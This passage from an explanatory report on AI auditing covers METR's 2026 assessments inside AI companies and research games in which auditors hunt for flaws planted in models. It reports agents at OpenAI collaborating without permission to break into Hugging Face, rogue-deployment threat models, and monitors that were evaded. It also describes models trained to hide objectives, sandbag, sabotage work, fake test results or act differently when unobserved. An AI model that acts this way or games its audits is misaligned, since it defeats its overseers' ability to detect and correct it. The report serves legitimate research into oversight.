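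Public authorities could instead appoint the auditors or do the audits themselves. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing systems in fields such as aviation, nuclear energy and finance. Governments tended to do more of the auditing where accidents could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain and the evidence was secret. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies be directly involved in testing for critical risks when the tests require access to a model's internals. Private firms under public oversight could do the more routine work, and public money and industry fees would fund the system. However, the comparison did not measure which systems catch the most problems.

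Public appointment also has drawbacks. Tendering is slow, outside experts may lack the security clearance to see the evidence, and Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. Appointed auditors also have a reason to please whoever appoints them. Debadityo Sinha of the Indian legal think tank Vidhi told Mongabay India that the agency overseeing the country's new auditors could become "pliant to industry or government pressures" if it isn't independent. A government that wants its national AI companies to succeed might also prefer lenient auditors. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) proposes giving several auditors with different interests early access to a model, none of them chosen by the developer. If they worked separately, one captured auditor could not easily hide a problem that the others had found. But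 the developer would have to open its systems to all of them, and there are few qualified teams.

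## METR's 2026 assessments inside AI companies

The companies that develop the most capable AI models can mostly refuse an audit, unlike the factories in Gujarat, so an evaluator who wants more access than a customer gets has to negotiate for it. METR, a nonprofit that tests such models, negotiated this access with several companies in 2026. It studied unreleased models, internal data and the records of a serious incident, and it was unusually frank about the terms it had accepted. Its work is therefore a good test of what conclusions voluntary access can support.

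### Four companies and a silent exit

In February 2026 METR began a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use in their own work. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, for example by writing and running programs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assesses whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

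Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. METR also received private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. It wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report about all four companies.

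METR assessed whole companies, whereas most outside evaluators assess one model around the time of its release. METR's approach suits the risk better, because an agent that staff use inside a company can cause trouble long before any customer sees it. METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessments in late 2026.

METR had access to evidence that an ordinary tester could not get. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), companies privately told METR about incidents in which their agents had misbehaved. A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so an AI that has to write out its reasoning would find it much harder to evade them.

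METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this reassurance to weaken within months.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR calls this a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements. But they could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Each company received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. Most importantly, until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave the pilot for any reason without an announcement,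 apparently even after reading METR's private findings.

If companies can withdraw from an assessment without readers knowing, METR's reports can make serious problems look rarer than they are. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 companies join assessments like this one and six of them (30%) have a serious problem. METR finds all six problems, but three of those companies then withdraw, as do two of the 14 sound companies, for reasons unrelated to safety. METR's reports now cover 15 companies, three of which have a problem, so the rate appears to be 20% instead of 30%.

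Of the five companies that withdrew, 60% have a problem, but a reader can't distinguish them from the 20 that never joined. Across all 25, the rate is 36%, so a reader who finds that a company is missing from the reports should raise the estimated chance that it has a problem only from 30% to 36%. If METR had published the name of every company that joined, the reader could have raised the estimate to 60% for the five that left.

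Job applicants in New York face a similar difficulty when they find no posted audit. The option to exit silently does less to weaken METR's findings about the companies that stayed, but it gives those companies some bargaining power. METR says that its work relies on good relationships with developers, and that this is partly why it offered a silent exit and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so the report gives little help to a customer choosing between Google's models and Meta's.

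These pressures mostly push towards a more favorable report. This makes METR's alarming conclusion, that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, easier to trust than its reassuring one, that they could not make it last. METR stands by both conclusions, but it also says that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", which seems accurate.

### Six days at OpenAI

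In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents taking a test of hacking skill worked together without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited METR to investigate. The investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI supplied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

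METR had the narrow task of answering seven questions about the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the transcripts it read came from 7 July or later. It did not examine earlier incidents during training, a later break-in by agents at OpenAI itself, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. It did not see OpenAI's separate report before publication or check the claims in it. It also could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had withdrawn the model, even from OpenAI's own researchers.

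OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

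Three people could not read all 1,300 transcripts in six days. Each person would have had to read about 72 a day, and the transcripts were extremely long. METR therefore left much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as "often-unreliable". It mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the incident. One AI reader failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. METR asked a second AI reader to check, and the second reader replied that the first might have overstated the problem.

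METR saw no sign that either AI reader had deliberately misled it. But a second AI reader adds little protection if a model from the same family as those that misbehaved has the same blind spots or would cover for them. The investigators could catch such errors only in the transcripts they read themselves.

Critics called OpenAI's terms far too restrictive. Some thought the team was too small and asked why the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems was excluded. Others said nobody should call the work independent when OpenAI could edit the report and decline to invite METR next time. One critic wanted METR to have the access and editorial freedom that government investigators have after a transport accident. Another thought METR should have publicly withdrawn rather than accept the limits.

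METR replies that its access grew when it asked for more. The original plan was two days on site. After METR questioned in its first draft how OpenAI had put the data together, OpenAI invited the team back for two more days. When METR noted gaps in the transcripts in its second draft, OpenAI invited the team back again and provided a fuller set. METR says the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigations of such incidents.

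The return visits are good evidence that OpenAI wanted more than publicity, since it could easily have stopped after two days. But they mostly produced more data on the behaviour METR had come to study, so METR's account of what the agents did has much better support than any conclusion about OpenAI would have. A customer could not infer from the report that OpenAI had fixed the cause, or that nothing similar was happening elsewhere in the company.

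The precedent is also fragile, because no developer has to follow it. METR admits that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. The worry is sensible for an organisation that depends on invitations, but readers still have to allow for its effect on what METR published.

### Evaluators with a desk

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed that outside evaluators should work inside every leading AI company all the time, with much the same access as employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and said that Anthropic would adopt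 the idea whatever its competitors did.

His reason was that Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An embedded evaluator can look for what the company left out. The OpenAI investigation shows why this could matter, because METR learned what was missing from its data only after it had started work.

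Evaluators who share an office with the people they examine may come to like them. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who wants auditors to have access to staff, told Krywko that auditors who go to Friday drinks with employees find it hard to criticise the company afterwards. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Chiodo's demands for access to staff and distance from them are hard to combine, because auditors and staff become friends through the same conversations that are most informative. Short assignments would help, but each new team would have to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

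Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, says that it is not. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants. He also objects that, even if METR refuses cash, free use of a company's models is worth a lot of money.

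Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR's small size is a serious practical limit. Anthropic has given six METR employees access, and teams of that size at all four companies in the spring assessment would require 24 people, about two-thirds of METR's staff.

Amodei's comparison with banks is weakest on authority. A bank supervisor works for the government, and the bank cannot make the supervisor leave. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported the offer as permanent, but as Gyges points out, Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. This is the most important of his objections, because METR would still depend on the company's permission even if it hired more people and adopted stricter rules on friendships.

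### What Anthropic let METR publish

METR had been working at Anthropic since 12 August. By 29 October it had devoted the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the new employee-like access on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and a place to work, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

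One early result suggests that such access is worth having. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR could read the private version of that report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

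The difference matters because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for how much AI speeds up its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Testing from outside would not have revealed the gap between the two versions. METR published the gap, which is also some evidence against capture, although this was one disagreement, early in the relationship, on a point where Anthropic had already expressed uncertainty in its private report.

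On the same day, 5 November, METR published a larger report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is harder for an outsider to use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. But METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

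A reader can still examine the part of the argument that relies on benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used those scores to estimate a speed-up factor of 1.9, and that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on METR's choices in the analysis. The public evidence is therefore compatible with anything from almost no speed-up to a near tripling. For anything more precise, the reader has to trust METR's reading of the hidden material. METR says that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert's opinion on it would be especially valuable.

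Six weeks earlier, Cotra, one of the OpenAI investigators, had argued against relying on evaluators' judgment in this way. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) said that the science of losing control of AI is too young for an evaluator simply to certify a company as safe. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can disagree with them and companies find it harder to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. She thinks that a careful reader can interpret the OpenAI report about as well as she can. Readers can't interpret the November report on Anthropic as well as its evaluators can, and it comes much closer to the evidence-laundering that Buck described.

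The terms of METR's engagements have varied considerably, sometimes within a single company. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, was still done under older terms.

| Engagement, 2026 | What the company could block | What METR told readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies, May | Any non-public information about itself; it could also leave unseen | Only redactions that METR judged highly relevant |
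| OpenAI, August | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text does not mention |
| Anthropic, October (older terms) | Any part of the review, or all of it | Anthropic had removed nothing |
| Anthropic, November | Any non-public information | Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence |

A right to reveal that a company has made redactions is valuable because it lets readers know how much they are taking on trust, which they can't know when an evaluator leaves without saying so. Without that right, readers of the November report might have thought that the benchmark scores were METR's main evidence. But deeper access does not necessarily make the public report more informative, because an evaluator who sees more secrets also has more to leave out. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, which was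 light and drew on a single document.

Krywko reports Amodei's promise that Anthropic would redact only material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, and never a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But a finding can be both unfavourable and proprietary. Detailed figures on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, for example, would help its rivals and might also alarm the public. Anthropic decides which reason applies, and Edwards expects such decisions to be political and commercial rather than technical.

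### Keeping the secrets safe

Developers do have good reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study from the British defence think tank RUSI, draws on consultations with 39 experts and sorts the dangers into seven categories. For example, an evaluator might steal a model, or learn enough from its answers to rebuild some of its abilities. A criminal might steal an evaluator's password. Or a developer might forget to close an evaluator's account when the work ends, leaving an unmonitored way in.

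Hurel and colleagues rated these dangers for six types of access, from sending ordinary queries to handling training data and the computers that run the model. They aim to match safeguards to access, so that someone who only sends queries does not face the precautions suited to someone who handles the weights. They also recommend that developers and evaluators agree on shared tiers of access.

Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents in an August security update. In March, attackers stole one of its keys for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

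METR also limits what its own staff know by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes leaks less likely but presumably also leaves fewer colleagues who can check the researchers' conclusions.

Hurel and colleagues recommend some of the usual security rules, including need-to-know access and time limits. These two rules fit embedded evaluators badly, because such evaluators are useful largely for finding things they did not know to ask for. Having them work in the developer's office, on the developer's equipment, is a reasonable compromise that keeps confidential information on site. This arrangement could also let the developer record which files the evaluators open, so the contract should say who may see those records.

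Better security might persuade developers to show evaluators more, but it would not let the public read more. METR had already seen the evidence that Anthropic removed in November. Someone else who can keep a secret, such as a second evaluator or a government agency, could check METR's interpretation by reading the full report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, credits Anthropic for allowing the assessment at all and suggests that Congress subpoena the company to see the rest.

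Voluntary access has continued to spread. METR now also lists a test of OpenAI's internal systems for monitoring agents among its work, and several companies have signed a White House accord that promises cooperation with outside evaluators. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed writing embedded evaluators into law. If a law gave evaluators a right of entry, they could publish an unwelcome finding without worrying that the company would refuse to let them back in. The law would still have to specify who decides what counts as proprietary, because a developer that made that decision alone could admit the evaluators and keep most of their evidence from everyone else.

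## Experiments in which auditors search for planted flaws

Nobody can count the problems that METR's evaluators missed inside the four AI companies, because nobody has a complete list of the problems there. Researchers can get around this by planting a flaw themselves. In an auditing game, one team (the red team) trains a model to have a particular flaw, and usually to hide it. Another team (the blue team) has to find the flaw without knowing anything about it. If blue teams using some method find 60 out of 100 planted flaws, the method's sensitivity is about 60% for flaws of that kind. If the red team also hands over some sound models, the game also measures the false-alarm rate, which the hospital in the earlier example had to guess along with the sensitivity.

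### Four teams and one hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the game that most later work builds on, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The red team planted a flaw by training a chatbot to pursue high scores from reward models, even where this made its answers odd or unhelpful. Reward models are programs that score a chatbot's answers during training so that it learns to give answers people like. They make mistakes that a chatbot can learn to exploit.

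Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) explain how the red team trained its model and repeat the process with a public model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The red team first trained the model on invented documents about some 50 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that end by recommending a film. It then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and not to admit this when questioned. In the replication, the model also exploited biases that the researchers had left out of the training examples, so it had apparently learned a general aim rather than a list of habits.

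According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three of the four auditing teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found its hidden objective. The fourth team could only use the model through its API, and did not find the objective despite extensive efforts.

This fits the argument by Casper and colleagues that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, but four teams are a very small sample. Three of the four succeeded, a rate of 75% with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 19% to 99%. In the hospital's calculation, a sensitivity of 19% leaves a risk of 8.7% after a clean report, while 99% leaves a risk of about 0.1%. The evidence that access made the difference is also weak. If all four teams were equally likely to fail, and exactly one did, it had a one-in-four chance of being the team with the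 least access.

The winning teams also had access to both the model's weights and its training data, and the data may have helped them more. It included documents describing the biases the model exploited, whereas a flaw that arises by accident rarely comes with a written description. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a design that could separate such effects. In each of three audit tasks, one of which is telling whether a model's reply is a lie, it varies how many of the model's internal layers the auditor can read, how many queries the auditor can make and how large a detector the auditor trains.

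Marks and colleagues also tried two techniques that don't require access to the model's weights. When the model wrote the user's next message instead of its own reply, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases. When it continued a third-person description of the assistant, 11.4% did. In the replication, both techniques almost completely stopped working after the researchers trained the model to hide its objective. The replicators found a pattern of internal activity that appeared as the model exploited several different biases, but they already knew what they were looking for, and they did not run a game to test whether a blue team would notice it.

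A more basic limit is that all four teams looked for the same flaw. Testing more teams would give a more precise estimate of how hard that flaw is to find, but would show very little about how hard other flaws are to find.

### Games with innocent models

Marks and colleagues gave every team a flawed model, so their game could not show how often auditors would report a flaw in a sound one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested for both missed flaws and false alarms in a game led by Britain's AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means performing worse on a test than the model can, which can make a dangerous ability look smaller than it is.

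The red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbaggers. The other three were sound but could have odd, harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. The blue team worked for up to 160 person-hours and classified one model correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly classified all three sound models as sandbaggers. It then got up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly. Random guessing would have classified 2.5 models correctly on average.

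Deeper access did help. When the blue team trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question, its full ability returned. But the same training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. That may be enough for some audits, since an auditor who can restore a model's full ability can measure that ability without determining whether the model was hiding it. Taylor and colleagues warn, however, that full ability may be easier to restore in the models they trained to sandbag than in models that start sandbagging without being deliberately trained to.

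The auditor did much better in a game at Anthropic. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that the company runs before it releases a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data, and added two benign ones. Petri, a program in which one AI model invents scenarios to test another, produced about 2,100 test conversations. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar part in Anthropic's real audits, reviewed the results and correctly identified all five models within two hours.

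Bowman had to read some of the conversations himself because Petri's overall summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had correctly flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but it left them out of its summaries, and they barely changed the averages, which covered many other conversations. An auditor who reads only the summaries may therefore miss evidence that Petri has already found.

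These saboteur models had no training in concealment, whereas the red team in the sandbagging game was trying to beat the auditors. A serious audit should at least catch all three, and with so few cases the confidence interval for the detection rate still extends down to 29%. Anthropic's staff also both planted the flaws and searched for them, and they know the models far better than an outside auditor would.

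### AuditBench

A person can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and there are too few skilled auditors to keep finding new ones. AI agents can start afresh every time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes an agent that could chat with a model, search its training data and inspect its internals. It solved the game from Marks and colleagues in 13% of runs, and in 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many copies. Searching the training data and inspecting the internals were key to winning. These figures may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic had developed it on the same game. Another agent, which looked for many kinds of bad behaviour at once, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read through the suspicious conversations it collected.

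In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used agents to run auditing games on a much larger scale. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each to show one of 14 behaviours. Some versions flatter the user in nearly every conversation. Others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, invent citations about AI safety, or give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

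The team made four versions of each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of concealing it. To plant a behaviour, they trained the model either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a summary of the work that, without concealment training, the document-trained models admitted to their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained models on about 9%. The stronger kind of concealment training cut these rates to about 2% and 1% respectively.

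The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. After an investigation of fixed length, it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The team ran 16 audits of every model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 audits.

Every set of tools let the agent chat with the model as an ordinary user would. Some sets added black-box techniques, such as writing the first words of the model's reply, making it write the user's next message, or having it continue a raw piece of text. The agent could try these one at a time or have another AI model write a varied batch of prompts, run them and return the results. The white-box tools read or altered the model's internal activity. No tool searched the training data, so AuditBench can't show whether searching the data decided the outcome of the game run by Marks and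 colleagues.

| What the agent could use | How often it found the planted behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus black-box tricks tried one at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat, plus results from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus automated batches of reply openings | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus automated batches of user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus automated batches of text to continue | 58.0% |
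| Chat, plus an internal adjustment meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The white-box tools never matched the best black-box ones. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. With the stronger concealment training, they averaged three or four percentage points below chat alone.

AuditBench is good evidence that auditors can waste white-box access, but it supports only rather weakly the conclusion that they don't need the weights. The auditor was a small model using a few particular tools, and it never tried training the models it was auditing, which was the most effective method in the sandbagging game. The best black-box tools also need more control over the audited model's input than a chat window allows.

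How the red team planted the flaw affected detection more than most of the tools did. The best tool in the table found about 85% of behaviours in document-trained models but, by subtraction, only about 31% in conversation-trained ones. If the hospital had relied on this tool, the risk of a flaw after a clean report would have been 1.8% for a document-trained model and 7.4% for a conversation-trained one. The tool's overall rate of 58% is an average of the two, so a different mix of models would have changed it.

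Both figures also rely on the hospital's assumption that auditors wrongly flag 5% of sound systems. AuditBench can't test that assumption because it contains no sound models. Its rule of ten guesses is also generous, since a developer who was sent ten suspicions, most of them wrong, would soon stop reading the list.

### Why a useful tool may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested tools without the agent by checking whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Some tools passed this test but did not make the agent any more successful. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations.

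The agent often barely used the tool. In two-thirds of the audits where it could make the model continue raw text, it never did. When it could write the opening words of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have said anyway. Automating the tricks helped because the agent no longer made these decisions.

Tools also distracted the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as an agent with chat alone, and many of its questions pursued ideas from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. With Petri's results, the agent identified the flaw in 41 of 64 audits of models that defer to mistaken users, up from 17 without them. But for models that withhold help to protect animals, it identified the flaw in only 37 of 64 audits, down from 60. The honesty adjustment did more damage, because the adjusted models often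 admitted to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

Finally, the agent could see the right evidence and fail to understand it. In one planted behaviour, the model fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A white-box tool showed internal activity associated with the format of programming-contest problems, which was a strong hint, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

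People make similar mistakes, though perhaps less often than Haiku 4.5, and stronger agents may close some of the gap. For now, readers can learn little about an audit's sensitivity from a report that lists impressive tools. They need to know how often that auditor, with those tools, has found flaws that someone else planted.

### Testing a suspicion by training the model

An auditor who suspects a particular flaw can test for it by training the model a little. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but let the training change only a small random share of the parameters it would normally adjust. A model that already has the tendency should pick up the behaviour more easily than one that has to learn it from scratch.

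They score how strongly the model shows the behaviour after this limited training, and divide that score by its score after unrestricted training. A ratio near 1 means the limited training was enough. They then compare the ratio with those of other models, or of unrelated behaviours in the same model. If the share is too small, the model learns nothing, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour and the ratios no longer differ.

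To test the method, Kane and colleagues made five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved, for example by leaving out warnings about obvious dangers, but only when its instructions implied that nobody was checking its answers. Ten standard attempts to make the models reveal this failed to distinguish the flawed models from their counterparts, but limited training with a 5% share distinguished them in all five pairs.

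The method also worked on behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, pretend to have run computer code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With a 5% share, the ratio was 0.64 for pretending to run code and 0.00 for the other two. This is some of the best evidence that such a method can carry over from planted flaws to natural ones, although it covers only three behaviours.

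Kane and colleagues also used models from AuditBench, and first checked that the planted behaviours were present. Under criteria fixed in advance, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to trigger it, and at a rate more than 20 percentage points above the original model's. Only 7 of the 13 models they screened passed. Those that failed included the models meant to flatter users, defer to their mistakes and favour Russia.

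If some planted flaws are barely present, auditors can hardly be blamed for missing them, and AuditBench's success rates would understate how well auditors perform. However, Kane and colleagues screened versions of a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, while the success rates in the table come from versions of Llama, all 56 of which showed their planted behaviour more often than the original Llama did. A model can also fail the screen because the original model already behaves in much the same way, which seems quite possible for flattery.

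Limited training distinguished all seven remaining models from the original, even though the training examples only resembled the planted behaviours. These seven were the clearest cases, and if the method would have missed the other six, its success rate across all 13 would be 54%. Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method misses flaws or raises false alarms, and they say they have not shown it to be a reliable auditing tool.

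It also addresses a narrower question than AuditBench does, because the auditor has to name the behaviour in advance and prepare examples of it. A flaw that nobody thought of will go unnoticed. The auditor also needs the weights, or a training service from the developer that permits this restricted training. A positive result does not show when the model would misbehave in practice. If the hospital feared that its software would leave allergies out of summaries, this method might confirm the tendency but would not identify the patients at risk.

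### One model, many scores

Petri's results depend heavily on how the auditor sets it up. In *Audit tools of the trade* (October 2026), Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues used Petri to test whether models follow harmful instructions, give in to a user who insists on a bad code change, or cheat on impossible programming tasks. One AI model acted as the auditor, another was the target, and a panel of three more scored the target's behaviour from 1 to 10.

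In some audits, the researchers gave the auditor a real codebase to make its scenarios more lifelike. In others, they gave it records of how the target had behaved on a published test of similar behaviour, with a short summary of that test. The table shows average cheating scores for one target, Grok 4.5, each based on 20 audits.

| Auditor | Nothing extra | Real program code | Past records and test summary |
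|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The same model can appear to cheat almost never or habitually, depending on the set-up. Most of the increase in the last column came from the summary, since it still appeared when the researchers left out the records. Perhaps the summary gave the auditor better ideas for tempting the target. The increase disappeared when Slater and colleagues described the cheating in different words, but real code still lowered the scores for three of the four pairs of auditor and target. For the other two behaviours, neither kind of material had a consistent effect.

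Slater and colleagues can't tell why real code lowers the score. It may make the auditor less inventive, so that the audit misses a flaw. Or the target may cheat less when a task looks real, and then the lower score is the better guide to everyday use. Models that behave differently when they seem to be under test are a problem for every method here. A planted flaw would have helped to answer the question, because the researchers would have known how much cheating there was to find.

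An auditor who wants to please a developer could try several set-ups and report only the one that makes the system look safest. Gujarat's auditors had to invent readings to make a factory look clean, but an AI auditor could make a system look safe using real test results. Requiring auditors to choose their set-up in advance, or to publish results from several, would make this harder. Slater and colleagues recommend trying out more than one auditor model before the main tests.

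Safety filters on commercial models can also block audits. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters blocked the audits of harmful instructions as a possible cybersecurity risk, except when the auditor had real code to work with. An outside auditor who relies on another company's model may therefore be unable to test the behaviours that matter most.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Red teams usually create them with brief training on one subject, which leaves fairly simple traces inside the model, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that flaws which develop gradually may be more diffuse. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* presents methods that exploit these traces by looking for the changes that the extra training makes to a model. One of the methods greatly improved on earlier results for AuditBench's document-trained models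 but hardly helped with the conversation-trained ones. The blue team in most games also knows that there is something to find, so it may search longer than an auditor who has examined 20 sound products in a row.

Planted flaws may also be harder to find than natural ones. Red teams train their models to resist questioning, while many natural flaws are easy to see once someone asks the right question. Taylor and colleagues point out that their game best represents a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators, and that flaws that arise by accident may be easier to detect. For instance, a model that sandbags without its developer intending it to might reveal this in its written reasoning.

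Nobody knows which effect is larger, and the answer probably differs from flaw to flaw. The most informative results are therefore failures on easy tests and successes on hard ones. An auditor who misses an open saboteur should not be trusted to find a subtle one, and an auditor who regularly beats a determined red team deserves some confidence even about other kinds of flaws. We learn much less about how an auditor would do on an ordinary product when the auditor finds an open saboteur or misses an expertly hidden one.

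Nobody knows how many flaws a real model has, so an auditor who finds three can't tell how many were missed. Two auditors working separately can make a rough estimate from how far their findings overlap, much as ecologists estimate a fish population by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose one auditor finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with six in common. The first auditor found six of the second's ten, which suggests that the first finds about 60% of all flaws. If 12 is 60% of the total, there are about 20 flaws. Together the auditors found 16, so about four remain. Auditors who use similar tools probably tend to find the same easy flaws, in which case the true number remaining is higher.

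A regulator could also mix planted flaws into real audits. The auditor would receive several versions of the product, some with flaws that a separate team had planted, without knowing which. Much like the backchecks in Gujarat, this would measure the sensitivity of that particular auditor, with the access it really had, on the product the hospital wants to buy. But training the flawed copies requires the developer's weights or its cooperation. The developer should not choose the flaws, since it could pick ones it knows the auditor will find.

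## Models that answer differently depending on who seems to be asking

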